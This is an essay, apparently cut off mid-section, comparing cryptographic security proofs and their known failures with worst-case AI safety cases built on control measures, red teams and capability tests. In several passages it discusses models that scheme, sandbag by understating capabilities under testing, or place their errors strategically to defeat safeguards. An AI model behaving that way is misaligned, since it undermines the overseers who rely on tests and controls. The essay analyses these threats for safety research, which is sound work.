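# When worst-case safety arguments about AI give real assurance

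## How a security proof works and what AI safety arguments take from it

A worst-case argument is an argument that a system stays safe whatever an adversary with stated powers does. Cryptographers have produced such arguments since the early 1980s and call them security proofs. A security proof shows that nobody with realistic computing power can defeat a particular method of encrypting or signing messages unless a well-studied problem turns out to be easy. In recent years AI researchers have begun to write similar arguments with an AI model as the adversary. They suppose that the model is trying to cause harm and argue that the precautions around it keep the outcome acceptable anyway. How much assurance such an argument gives depends on which parts of a security proof it has and where it substitutes something weaker.

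For most of its history cryptography had no proofs. A designer proposed a cipher, other people looked for an attack, and when someone found one the designer patched the cipher and the cycle repeated. Bellare and Rogaway, in the *Introduction* to their course notes on modern cryptography, object that under this method nobody ever knows when a design is finished, and confidence in it depends on the reputation of whoever tried to break it. They argue that a science needs a better basis than the fact that the codebreaker Don Coppersmith looked for an attack and found none. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, started the alternative, which is to define exactly what it would mean to break the scheme and then prove that breaking it is about as hard as something people already believe to be hard.

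### Adversaries, games and advantage

The adversary is the party assumed to be trying to make the system fail. Cryptographers usually model it as an algorithm with a limited running time and don't restrict how it works. Bellare and Rogaway's notes give a sample statement, roughly that an adversary who uses at most $t$ computing cycles breaks the scheme with probability at most $t/2^{200}$. An adversary with $2^{80}$ cycles would then succeed with probability at most $2^{-120}$. The bound does not depend on the method of attack, so it covers methods nobody has thought of yet, which makes it a worst-case statement.

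A security game defines what it means to "break the scheme". The game is a procedure between the adversary and a challenger, who stands in for the honest users. The challenger sets up the system and answers any requests the rules allow. The adversary wins if a stated condition holds at the end.

Wu, in *Cryptographic Definitions*, gives a short example for pseudorandom generators, which are functions that stretch a short random string into a longer one that should look random. The challenger sends the adversary one long string. In version 0 of the experiment the string comes from the generator, and in version 1 it is truly random. The adversary replies with a single bit, its guess at the version. Writing $b$ for the version and $b'$ for the reply, the adversary's advantage is

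$$\left|\Pr[b'=1 \mid b=0] - \Pr[b'=1 \mid b=1]\right|.$$

An adversary that always replies 1 has an advantage of zero, and so does one that replies by tossing a coin. An adversary that replies 1 to 60% of the truly random strings and to 50% of the generated ones has an advantage of 0.1, which is far too large for a secure generator. The generator is secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage, meaning that as the short string gets longer, the advantage shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the string's length.

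The subtraction removes the success an adversary could get by blind guessing. If an eavesdropper already knows that an encrypted message is either "buy" or "sell", a blind guess is right half the time, which is not a flaw in the encryption. When the adversary's task is to forge a signature, blind guessing almost never works, so the advantage is the probability of a successful forgery.

Cryptographers can rarely prove that every efficient adversary fails, so they start from a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that a given problem cannot be solved with feasible effort. A typical assumption is that some function is one-way, meaning it is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but mathematicians have struggled for centuries with recovering the primes from their product. Whether any function is one-way remains an open question. If a scheme's hardness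 assumption is false, the proof no longer guarantees that the scheme is secure.

### Turning a forger into an inverter

A security reduction connects the hardness assumption to the scheme by proving that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve the hard problem. The reduction for the Full Domain Hash signature scheme is short enough to follow from start to finish, and *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1996) presents it with all its quantities.

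The scheme uses the RSA function. A signer multiplies two secret primes to get a number $N$ and chooses two exponents, $e$ and $d$, so that raising a number to the power $e$ and then to the power $d$, keeping only the remainder after division by $N$ each time, gives back the original number. The signer publishes $N$ and $e$ and keeps $d$ secret. For example, take the toy values $N = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$. Cubing 4 gives 64, which leaves remainder 31, and raising 31 to the seventh power leaves remainder 4 again. Anyone can use the published numbers to get from 4 to 31. Getting back to 4 is easy for the signer, who has $d$, but at real key sizes this reverse step is assumed to be infeasible for everyone else.

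To sign a message $M$, the signer applies a hash function $H$, which turns a message of any length into a number in the range of the RSA function, and then computes the signature $x = H(M)^d \bmod N$. Anyone can check the signature by computing $x^e \bmod N$ and comparing it with $H(M)$. Forgery would be easy without the hash. With $N = 33$ and $e = 3$, for example, a forger could choose 4, compute $4^3 \bmod 33 = 31$, and present 4 as the signature on the "message" 31. Hashing means the forger would also have to find a message that hashes to 31.

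"Full domain" means that the hash values spread over the whole range. The industry standards of the time hashed messages into a small, highly structured part of it. Bellare and Rogaway knew of no attack on those standards, but the RSA assumption did not imply that the standards were secure, and the two wanted a proof for something so important.

The adversary is a forger that knows the public key and runs for time $t$. It can obtain signatures on up to $q_{sig}$ messages it chooses and compute up to $q_{hash}$ hashes. It wins if it produces a valid signature on any message that the signer never signed for it. The paper suggests $2^{30}$ signatures and $2^{60}$ hashes as reasonable limits. Few real forgers will ever get a billion signatures from a signer, so the definition errs on the side of giving the forger too much power.

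The proof assumes that RSA is hard to invert and that the hash function is ideal. An ideal hash function returns a fresh random number for each new message and the same number whenever that message comes up again.

Suppose a successful forger exists. The reduction uses it to build an inverter, which receives $N$, $e$ and a random target $y$, and must find the $x$ for which $x^e \bmod N = y$ without knowing $d$. The inverter runs the forger as a subroutine and plays the challenger, so it must supply hash values and signatures that pass for genuine ones.

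1. Let $q = q_{sig} + q_{hash}$. The inverter picks a random number $j$ between 1 and $q$, which amounts to a bet on which message the forger will eventually forge.
2. When the forger requests the hash of its $i$-th message, for any $i$ other than $j$, the inverter picks a random $r_i$ and returns $r_i^e \bmod N$. To the forger this is a random number, as it should be. But the inverter has worked backwards, and already holds $r_i$, which is a valid signature on that message.
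3. For the $j$-th message the inverter returns the target $y$. Since $y$ is random too, the forger has no way to notice.
4. When the forger requests a signature on its $i$-th message, the inverter returns $r_i$. (If the forger asks for a signature on message $j$, the bet is lost and the attempt fails.)
5. The forger stops and outputs a forged signature $x$. If the forgery is on message $j$, then $x^e \bmod N = y$, and $x$ is the answer the inverter was looking for.

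In the toy numbers, suppose the target is 31 and the bet is on message 2. For message 1, the inverter picks 2 and returns its cube, 8. For message 2, it returns 31. For message 3, it picks 5 and returns 26, the remainder of 125. The forger asks for a signature on message 1, receives 2, and confirms that 2 cubed is 8. If it then forges a signature on message 2, that signature must be 4, the only number in the range whose cube leaves remainder 31, so the forger has also inverted RSA for the target.

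Nothing the forger sees depends on $j$, so the bet comes off with probability at least $1/q$. And when it does, the difficulty in step 4 never arises, because a valid forgery has to be on a message the forger did not get signed. A forger that succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ therefore yields an inverter that succeeds with probability at least $\varepsilon/q$, in about the same time plus one exponentiation per request. Read in the other direction: if no inverter beats probability $\varepsilon'$, then no forger with slightly less time beats

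$$\varepsilon = (q_{sig} + q_{hash}) \cdot \varepsilon'.$$

The multiplier is this proof's tightness gap. The proof does not rule out that breaking the scheme is easier than solving the hard problem by up to this factor.

The argument relies on the ideal hash function in steps 2 and 3, where the inverter makes up the hash values. A real hash function is published code that a forger could run for itself, so the inverter could not plant the target. This argument therefore holds only for an idealised version of the scheme, and the user has to judge whether the difference from the version people actually run matters.

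### The parts of the proof and their AI counterparts

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide a security proof into four parts: a precise description of the system, a definition of the adversary, explicit assumptions, and the proof itself. Ideally, they add, a proof also comes with an interpretation that gives practitioners exactly the assurance the theorem supports. The two mathematicians have questioned how much such proofs guarantee since *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), and readers can use their list to check a proof for problems.

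A fair reading of the Full Domain Hash theorem is that a forger with the stated time and number of requests succeeds with at most the stated probability, provided RSA is as hard as people think and the hash function behaves ideally. A thief who copies the secret key $d$ from the signer's computer can sign anything without contradicting the theorem. Bellare and Rogaway acknowledge in their notes that cryptographers assume the key is safe on its machine and leave protecting it to computer security. They also place the method's central step in formulating the model and the definition, which involves no proof.

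The AI arguments come from a different tradition, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and the practice later spread to healthcare, cars and high-rise buildings. Since 2024, developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have taken an interest in it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Engineers traditionally kept safety cases separate from security cases, so an AI safety case that treats the model as an opponent combines two disciplines that have little experience working together.

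Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, break the justification into claims, arguments and evidence, and require a separate description of the system in its setting. They try this on an invented company whose robots work alongside people and which is deciding whether to let an AI coding agent write product code. The danger they examine is scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues its own aims. They also want whoever writes a safety case to find its simplifications and show that each is true enough for the decision. One could ask the same of anyone who relies on an ideal hash function.

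An inability argument, one of the two kinds of AI safety case that matter most here, rests on the claim that the model is not capable of causing the harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a published template of this kind for cyberattacks, which requires showing that the system cannot perform unsafe actions. The evidence comes from capability tests, which are only as reliable as the elicitation, meaning the effort to get the model to show everything it can do.

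A control argument relies on AI control, which means measures meant to keep outcomes acceptable even if the model is capable of causing harm and is trying to. Examples include monitoring the model's actions and limiting its access. The evidence usually comes from a red team, a group of people or AI systems that tries to break a safeguard to measure its strength. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, lists control as one of its four research areas, alongside risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, and societal resilience.

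| Part of a security proof | In Full Domain Hash | In an AI safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the system | Key generation, signing and checking | The model, plus the software, people and permissions around it |
| Definition of the adversary | A forger with limited time, signatures and hashes | The threat model: what the model wants, knows and can do, and what counts as failure |
| Assumptions | RSA is hard to invert; the hash is ideal | The tests revealed the model's real capabilities, or the red team attacked as well as the model could |
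| Proof | The reduction from forger to inverter | The chain of argument from the evidence to the safety claim |
| Interpretation | A bound on the probability of forgery | A decision to use the model in a stated setting |

Some cryptographers want to transfer the method to AI more literally. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) define a security game for AI systems that lets the analyst choose whether the adversary can inspect the model, tamper with the training data, or insert text into what the model reads. The winning condition is harder for them to define. Checking a forged signature takes one exponentiation and a comparison, but an AI system needs a test of whether a response was helpful and harmless. They concede that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for such general systems, so their game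 takes the test as given. Their adversary is also an outsider who attacks the model, whereas in a control argument the model is the adversary and the system under attack is everything around it.

### What each argument rests on

All these arguments have the same logical form. If someone could forge a signature, someone could invert RSA, and nobody can. If the model could cause this harm, it would have passed these capability tests, and it failed them. If the model could defeat this safeguard, the red team would have defeated it, and they did not.

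In the signature scheme, a theorem proves that the scheme is secure if RSA is hard to break, so only the assumption about RSA remains unproven. In an AI argument, both the assumption and the step from it to safety usually depend on evidence. Someone has to judge that a model that fails the tests could not cause the harm, or that a red team, in the weeks it had, was at least as resourceful as the model would be. A security proof also covers every possible adversary within the stated limits, while a red-team exercise samples only a few.

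The two fields differ most in the open half of the argument. Cryptography usually rests on a mathematical problem that anyone may attack. The problem is the same for everyone and doesn't change from year to year, and many systems rely on it, so one failed attempt to solve it counts as evidence for all of them. An AI argument usually rests on a measurement of one model or on the efforts of one red team, and the next model needs a new measurement. Outsiders may also have little to examine. Barrett and colleagues found that frontier developers do not supply the component safety cases that a customer could use to build its own control argument.

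A further difficulty is that a model may be able to tell that someone is testing it, and may then understate what it can do, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Number theory has no parallel to this, since an integer is equally hard to factor whether or not anyone is watching. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* ranks AI behaviour that undermines control among the major practical challenges to safety testing today. The problem is especially serious for a worst-case argument, which assumes that the model being tested is hostile.

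The contrast is a matter of degree, though. People believe RSA is hard to break because attacks on it have failed, so if the case for an AI safeguard resembles the old habit of trusting a design because Coppersmith could not break it, the case for RSA does too. But RSA has a precisely stated target, and people with no stake in the result have spent decades trying to break it. Feakins and colleagues make a related complaint from an engineering perspective, that developers of frontier AI tend to call a model safe because they found nothing wrong with it just before release. The safety case for an aircraft engine rests on design decisions made throughout its development, and the tests before release are one step among many.

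Theorems about AI systems could bring AI safety arguments somewhat closer to security proofs. In its 2025 research agenda, the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed looking for "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a training process given enough resources, such as good human data and training time, will produce a system that meets a specification. The team planned to pair each proof with evidence that real training comes close to the ideal process in the theorem, so the argument would still depend partly on measurements of a real model. It said that safety cases of this kind were still far off.

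### Why anyone assumes a hostile model

A worst-case argument assumes that the model is hostile in order to cover many possibilities at once, so a person can make the argument without believing the assumption. Cryptographers assume an adversary for the same reason. In Bellare and Rogaway's notes, the adversary may be a criminal organisation, a government or just bad luck. If a powerful opponent cannot disrupt a system, then noisy lines, software bugs and careless programmers will not disrupt it either.

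Let $B$ be the set of everything the adversary could do with its assumed powers. A worst-case argument establishes that the harm from any behaviour in $B$ stays below some limit. If a faulty model with no intentions behaves in some way $b_0$ that belongs to $B$, the same limit applies, even if nobody predicted the fault.

But a safeguard that copes with accidents may fail badly against an opponent. Suppose a model takes a million actions, of which a hundred are critical, and gets one in a thousand wrong. If the errors fall at random, the expected number of critical errors is 0.1. If the model chooses where to err, its thousand errors are enough to spoil all hundred critical actions, with the same measured error rate. UK AISI make this point about the guarantees they hope to obtain, which would typically allow a small fraction of failures. Standard learning theory treats those failures as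 random, but in the worst case for safety the model controls where they occur.

The argument applies only if $b_0$ is in $B$. The Full Domain Hash theorem covers forgers who request signatures and compute hashes. It gives no protection against a hardware defect that leaks the secret key, whether or not malice is involved. AI safety arguments have the same gap when they assume a clever adversary and then rely on its cleverness. For example, an argument might assume that a hostile model would avoid any act that was sure to expose it. That may be a sound assumption about a calculating opponent, but a malfunctioning model is not acting strategically and might commit exactly such an act. The argument therefore doesn't cover plain faults, which need a separate one.

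## What cryptographers dispute about proofs of security

Cryptographers agree on what the Full Domain Hash theorem establishes but disagree about how much it should reassure someone who has to rely on the scheme. They have argued about this in public, sometimes rudely, since 2004, when Koblitz and Menezes criticised several well-known security proofs and concluded that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography. Goldreich, who had written a two-volume book and dozens of articles in the tradition they criticised, called the paper's claims "utterly wrong" in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). Some researchers thought the *Journal of Cryptology* should not print the paper. In *Editor's Note*, Maurer (2007) defended his decision to print it as a "position paper", a new category for technical papers that contain opinions and no theorems.

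### Proof or argument

Koblitz and Menezes object first to the word "proof", because to most people it suggests certainty and something so technical that only specialists would dare to question it. They prefer "argument", because an argument can be convincing without being final, and any educated person may try to find fault with it. They worry that once a scheme counts as proven secure, people may stop trying to break it, and engineers may not realise that the proof relied on idealised assumptions. In a passage that Koblitz and Menezes quote, Degabriele, Paterson and Watson explain practitioners' distrust in a similar way. A practitioner who took a proof for an absolute guarantee may lose confidence in security proofs in general when an attack outside the proof's model breaks the scheme.

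The two critics still see uses for proofs. Writing one forces the designer to be precise. A finished proof rules out some kinds of attack, so both testers and attackers can concentrate on the others. If the designer can't get the reduction to work, the obstacle may point to a real weakness. But the critics deny that proofs can replace old-fashioned cryptanalysis, in which skilled people try to break the system. They quote the cryptographer Victor Shoup, who claimed two decades earlier that a reduction rules out every shortcut, including those nobody has imagined. They respond with a long list of schemes that people broke despite a proof, because the proof contained a mistake, an assumption was false, or the attacker did something the definition left out.

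### Goldreich's case for rigour

Goldreich begins with how cryptography differs from most disciplines, which study normal behaviour or departures from it that someone has already seen or can imagine. A cryptographer faces an opponent who acts after the design is finished and looks for whatever the designer did not expect. The designer's intuition is therefore an unreliable guide to security, because the outcome depends on what the adversary thinks of.

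He concludes that an argument may assume limits on the adversary's computing ability but should assume nothing about its strategy. The Full Domain Hash theorem satisfies this rule for RSA, since it fixes the forger's time and number of requests but not how the forger uses them. A designer who argues that attackers will try to factor $N$ and fail breaks the rule, since a forger might never try to factor anything.

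Goldreich also wants assumptions to be simple and clear. Every security proof rests on something unproved, but he argues that people can judge a simple assumption much better than the assumption that a whole system is secure. His example is zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Students who first meet the definition doubt that anything could satisfy it for a hard problem, and Goldreich knows of no intuitive reason to think otherwise. But such proofs exist if one-way functions exist, and that is much easier to believe, because everyone knows of processes that are hard to reverse. He also mentions a proposal by Moni Naor to classify assumptions by how hard it is to check a counterexample. If someone claims to have factored a large number, the claim is easy to check by multiplying the factors.

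His sharpest complaint is that Koblitz and Menezes transfer confidence from one scheme to another that only resembles it. If a reduction works for a scheme and an engineer then drops a step that looks unnecessary, the proof no longer applies. The proof was the only reason to believe the scheme was secure, so nobody has grounds to call the change insignificant. Resemblance is a poor guide in this field. For example, factoring integers seems infeasible, while factoring polynomials is easy.

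Goldreich sees the great advance of the 1980s more in what cryptographers proved than in the fact that they proved things. Some older texts required only that an attacker could not work out the secret key. A "cipher" that ignores the key and sends every message unencrypted meets that requirement. A cipher that encrypts only the second half of each message meets the requirement that an attacker can't recover the whole message. Lipton (2010), in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, gives a more extreme example. In 1976 he heard Gerry Popek describe a large project to prove that the core of an operating system leaked no data. Popek wrote on the blackboard the formula that his software had to satisfy, and Lipton went up and proved that every function satisfies it. Two more years of work would therefore have produced a correct proof that showed nothing about the software.

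Lipton does not share Koblitz's overall view, but he thinks the main question about any such proof is whether its definition covers all the attacks. Trevisan (2007), in *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, replies that formal definitions are the best way to get that coverage. He recalls a paper on electronic voting that listed seven or more security requirements and still missed some. The modern method is to describe an ideal election, in which everyone votes in secret and only the total is revealed, and require that an attacker can achieve nothing in the real protocol that it could not achieve in the ideal one. Trevisan adds that, unlike an optimisation algorithm, which a programmer can test on real problems, a protocol can't be tested against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so only a formal analysis can cover every attack within a model.

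That is right, but the phrase "within a model" limits what it covers. Herley and van Oorschot, whom Koblitz and Menezes also quote, accept that failed attacks can never demonstrate that a system is unbreakable. They point out that a proof can't either, because it concerns a mathematical system rather than the real one people use. They think it is more useful to ask how well the proven properties carry over to the real system.

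### A position in between

In *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, Damgård accepts most of what Koblitz and Menezes say about unproved assumptions, loose reductions and limited models. He notes that Bellare, an advocate of "practice-oriented" provable security, had made such points before. But he thinks Koblitz and Menezes draw the wrong conclusion from these points.

Damgård's example is Daniel Bleichenbacher's attack on an older industry standard for RSA encryption, which exploited a design flaw that let him avoid inverting the RSA function. If the standard had come with a reduction to RSA that covered attackers who submit ciphertexts of their own choosing, the attack would have been impossible, because any efficient attack would have given an efficient way of inverting RSA. Even a reduction with a large tightness gap would have ruled it out. Such a reduction helps little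 in choosing key sizes, but it shows that the design has no shortcut around the hard problem, and in Damgård's experience most design errors show up as shortcuts of this kind.

Koblitz and Menezes complain that designers add needless complications just to make a proof work. Damgård answers that an ingredient that seems superfluous may block an attack that even the designers don't know about. There are cases of both, so neither side can settle this in general. Damgård doesn't object to engineers leaving out such an ingredient for speed, provided they understand that they are taking a risk beyond the usual one.

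### The random oracle as a test case

The two camps disagree most concretely about the ideal hash function in the Full Domain Hash proof, which cryptographers call a random oracle. Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, offered it as a bridge between theory and practice. The designer proves a scheme secure with a random oracle and then replaces the oracle with a well-chosen real hash function. Schemes made this way were much more efficient than the alternatives of the time, but no theorem guarantees that they stay secure after the replacement.

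Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, showed that replacing a random oracle with a real hash function can fail completely. A simplified version of their idea adds one instruction to any secure signature scheme. Before signing a message, the signer runs it as a computer program, with the message itself as input. If the output matches the message's hash, the signer publishes the secret key.

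With a random oracle, this addition does almost no harm. The hash is a fresh random number, so a program written beforehand can match it only by luck. If hashes are 256 bits long, an attacker who tries $2^{60}$ messages succeeds with probability at most $2^{60} \cdot 2^{-256} = 2^{-196}$. With a real hash function, the attacker submits the function's published code as the message. Running that code on the message produces the message's hash, so the signer gives away the key. This attack works against every real hash function, and designers could make almost any scheme insecure in a similar way.

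"The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited" ends with three separate conclusions because Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi could not agree on one. Canetti called the random oracle a bad abstraction. He pointed out that using it also removes the main benefit of a reduction, since someone might break every real version of a scheme without solving the hard problem behind it. Goldreich was willing to keep it as a sanity check, which means discarding designs that fail and inferring nothing about those that pass. By 2006 he wanted to abolish it, because too many people mistook the check for a real proof of security. Halevi said he would much rather see standards built on schemes with a random-oracle proof than on schemes without one, but it bothered him that theory could not explain why they remained unbroken. He found pure luck an unacceptable explanation. Attacks might exist that nobody had found,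 though that becomes less likely every year, or the schemes in use might have some protective feature that nobody had identified.

Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *The random oracle model*, looked back over two decades and found no evidence that a proof's reliance on a random oracle indicates a real weakness in the scheme. They regard the known counterexamples as contrived, and they argue that attempts to avoid random oracles have done damage. One such attempt is a variant of RSA signatures in which Bob publishes a modulus $n$ and a number $t$. His signature on a message with hash $h$ is the number $s$ for which $s^h \bmod n = t$. Suppose $h = 5$ and $s = 4$. A thief can choose his own modulus, say 35, compute $4^5 \bmod 35 = 9$, and publish 35 and 9 as his public key. Bob's signature now passes as the thief's on the same message, so if the message is a winning lottery entry, the thief can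 claim the prize. Ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed exponent resist this attack.

Goldreich distrusts the label "contrived" because what looks artificial in one setting may be natural in another, and an adversary can look for the setting it needs. Cryptographers once thought it far-fetched that an attacker could get any ciphertext it chose decrypted, but attacks of that kind later harmed real systems. Damgård adds the example of an ordinary-looking scheme by Jesper Buus Nielsen, in which the sender encrypts a random number $r$ and uses the hash of $r$ to mask the message. With a random oracle, the scheme has a strong property called non-commitment, which means that someone can produce a fake ciphertext and later make it appear to contain any message. They do this by leaving the hash of $r$ undecided until they know the message. A real hash function already determines the hash of $r$, and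 a theorem shows that without a random oracle no scheme of this one-message form can have the property. When Damgård wrote, it was still unknown whether an eavesdropper could exploit its absence.

More recent work has weakened the defence further. The Fiat–Shamir transformation, from 1986, lets a computer prove to strangers that it ran a program correctly. In the original interactive version, the prover commits to its work, then a verifier checks randomly chosen steps. Under Fiat–Shamir, a hash of the commitment picks the steps, so the prover can produce the whole proof alone. This is secure if the hash function is a random oracle. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) reports that Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov proved false statements in a commercially available system based on Fiat–Shamir, whichever hash function the system used.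 They wrote a program that takes its own hash as input, works out which steps the verifier will check, and arranges its computation so that those steps pass.

Polyhedra, the company concerned, quickly issued a patch. The known fixes require the program under examination to be simpler than the hash function, so that it can't contain the hash function's code, but some applications may not be able to accept that restriction. Experts disagree about the danger. Justin Thaler told Quanta Magazine that he worries more, for now, about ordinary bugs, whereas Canetti thought an attacker might well slip the malicious code into a complicated program unnoticed. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, still considers the circumstances highly contrived and expects no practical break. Fenzi's *How to prove more false statements* (2026) calls the earlier counterexamples contrived and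 the 2025 targets natural, and extends the limitations to another way of encoding computations. In 2019 Koblitz and Menezes could write that every known failure involved a contrived protocol with no relation to practice. That claim is no longer safe to make, though it remains true of plain signature schemes such as Full Domain Hash.

### What makes an unrealistic model harmless

In both the 1998 and 2025 attacks, the attacker gets the hash function's own code into a part of the system that runs programs. A Full Domain Hash signer hashes the message and raises the result to a power, without ever running the message as a program. Not running programs may be part of the protective feature Halevi was looking for, but it can't be all of it, since Nielsen's scheme runs no programs either.

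The issue is easier to see in symbols. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be all the attacks an adversary can afford, and let $\mathcal{B}$ be those that use the hash function only by asking for its values. A random-oracle proof limits the success of attacks in $\mathcal{B}$. Anyone who relies on the scheme also needs to believe that

$$\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \Pr[A \text{ wins}] \approx \max_{A \in \mathcal{B}} \Pr[A \text{ wins}].$$

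Koblitz and Menezes cite Daniel Bernstein's suggestion to read random oracle proofs as assuming that the attack will not exploit any feature of the hash function. On this reading, the random oracle is an assumption about the adversary's strategy, which is the kind of assumption Goldreich rules out.

Koblitz and Menezes accept the random oracle model because a well-designed hash function has no visible structure for an attacker to use, and people have looked for a long time without finding any. They are much more suspicious of the generic group model, which similarly treats the elements of a mathematical group as featureless labels, because real groups have plenty of structure. A security proof for Bluetooth pairing simplified the group in this way, and nine years later attackers broke the real protocol by tampering with coordinates that the proof had ignored. So an unrealistic model is harmless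 if the adversary can't use what it leaves out. Believing that the adversary can't requires both a reason why the omitted details should be useless and a record of capable people failing to use them.

### What follows for arguments about AI

A red team stands in for the adversary as $\mathcal{B}$ stands in for $\mathcal{A}$, but it covers far fewer strategies, perhaps a few hundred. A developer who relies on it has to assume that the model has no strategy much better than the best one the team found.

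This is the wrong kind of assumption by Goldreich's standard. It also isn't simple, since it concerns one model, one set of safeguards and one group of testers. It does badly by Naor's measure too, because the counterexample might be a successful attack that nobody recognises. An inability argument seems closer to Goldreich's standard, because it limits what the adversary can do. But the limits he had in mind, such as a number of computing steps, hold whatever the adversary tries, while a test score reflects the approaches the model happened to take on that test.

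Koblitz and Menezes's view is more favourable to red-teaming, which is much the same activity as the cryptanalysis they consider indispensable. Their defence of random oracles is harder to apply to red-teaming, because it rests on more than twenty years of published attempts to find a practical failure, and a single red-team exercise has no such record. Goldreich's complaint about resemblance also applies to a developer who updates the model and keeps relying on the old red-team result.

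A developer can reduce the red team's work by ruling out whole classes of strategy by other means. Damgård and the two critics all see proofs as useful for this purpose. For example, if someone can establish that a model has no network connection without relying on the model's behaviour, the red team need not sample ways the model might misuse one. The assumption about strategy then has to cover only the remaining routes.

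## Comparing the adversary and system in the argument with the real ones

A proof that an AI model has no network connection is useful only if the computer it runs on has none, and developers have sometimes found that a supposedly closed test environment was open. So the first thing to check in a worst-case argument is whether it describes the system that will run and the adversary that system will face. A correct argument about a slightly different system can fail to protect anyone. In well-documented cases from cryptography, attackers got in through a detail that a correct proof had left out.

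### Web encryption, 2001 to 2013

Browsers and websites encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS. In the versions at issue here, the sender first computed an authentication tag, a short code that lets the receiver detect tampering. The sender then added padding to bring the message and tag up to a whole number of blocks, and encrypted everything. Krawczyk (2001) showed in *The order of encryption and authentication for protecting communications* that authenticating first and encrypting second is not safe in general. He gave an example of a cipher with perfect secrecy that becomes totally insecure when combined with a tag in this order. But he proved that the order is safe with the kinds of cipher TLS used, and concluded that the standard implementations of the time "are safe".

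Krawczyk's model differed from TLS in two ways that attackers eventually exploited. First, it had no padding, because every message filled a whole number of blocks and the tag filled exactly one more. Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton pointed out a decade later, in *Tag Size Does Matter*, that this never happens in TLS. Second, the model started the encryption of each packet from a fresh random value, whereas TLS 1.0 reused the last block of the previous packet.

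The first was the padding attack, which Canvel, Hiltgen, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux published in 2003. Each padding byte in TLS is set to the number of other padding bytes, so a single padding byte has the value 0, two padding bytes both have the value 1, and so on. TLS also chained its blocks together so that flipping a bit in one encrypted block flips the same bit in the next block after decryption. Suppose an attacker wants to know $x$, the last byte of some block.

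1. The attacker cuts the message off after that block, so that the receiver will treat $x$ as padding.
2. The attacker flips some bits in the block before it, so that $x$ decrypts to $x \oplus \delta$, where $\delta$ is the pattern of flipped bits.
3. The receiver rejects the message, since the tag can't match. But the widely used OpenSSL software rejected badly formed padding faster, because it then skipped the tag check.
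4. A slow rejection therefore means that the padding was well formed. That nearly always means $x \oplus \delta = 0$, so $x = \delta$.

An attacker has only 256 patterns to try. Each attempt ends the session, so the attack works best on something like a password that a program resends whenever it reconnects. Krawczyk's theorem is still true despite the attack, because its model has no padding and therefore no padding errors for an attacker to time.

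TLS 1.1 repaired this in 2006 by having the receiver check the tag even when the padding was bad, treating the message as if it had no padding. For these messages, the check covered slightly more data and took slightly longer. The TLS 1.1 standard acknowledged the difference, which was not believed to be large enough to exploit.

In 2011 Paterson and colleagues analysed the scheme with its padding included and proved it secure as long as the tag is not too short. Including the padding also led them to a new attack. If the tag was shortened to 80 bits, as an extension to the standard allowed, an attacker who could read and alter traffic could have told an encrypted "YES" from an encrypted "NO". Their proof assumed that neither the content nor the timing of the receiver's error messages reveals why it rejected a message, and they warned that the result might not hold otherwise.

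It didn't hold for the software in use. In *Lucky Thirteen* (2013), AlFardan and Paterson measured the leftover timing difference and used it to recover plaintext. Against OpenSSL, an attacker on the same local network needed about $2^{23}$ (eight million) sessions to recover one block. For login cookies, they estimated that an attacker with malicious code running in the victim's browser would need about eight thousand sessions per byte. Every implementation they examined was vulnerable in some form. Another group had independently noticed the timing difference but dismissed it as too small to measure over a network. Koblitz and Menezes describe the episode as a repeating cycle of proofs and attacks, and note that TLS 1.3 abandoned this way of encrypting in 2018.

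The 2011 proof failed in a more useful way than the 2001 proof. A website operator who read Krawczyk's assurance had no reason to think about padding, while a reader of the 2011 paper knew to measure how long the server takes to reject a bad message. Both the people who wrote the standard and the other group had looked at that time and guessed that it was harmless, so someone still has to test a simplification even when it is stated.

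### Bluetooth pairing

The Bluetooth proof that ignored coordinates failed because of a detail that seemed even more harmless. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each picks a secret number, multiplies a public point on an elliptic curve by it, and sends the result to the other. Each then multiplies the point it received by its own secret number. Both get the same point, from which they derive a key. An intruder in the middle could set up a separate key with each device, so both devices display a six-digit check number computed from the exchanged points and some random values, and the user confirms that the numbers match. The designers wanted an intruder to have at most a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding.

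Lindell (2009), in *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode*, gave what he called a rigorous proof, without random oracles, that this mode is secure. In the protocol he analysed, the check number depends on both the $x$ and $y$ coordinates of each point, but real devices used only $x$. Leaving out $y$ seems harmless because, for a point on the right curve, $x$ determines $y$ except for its sign.

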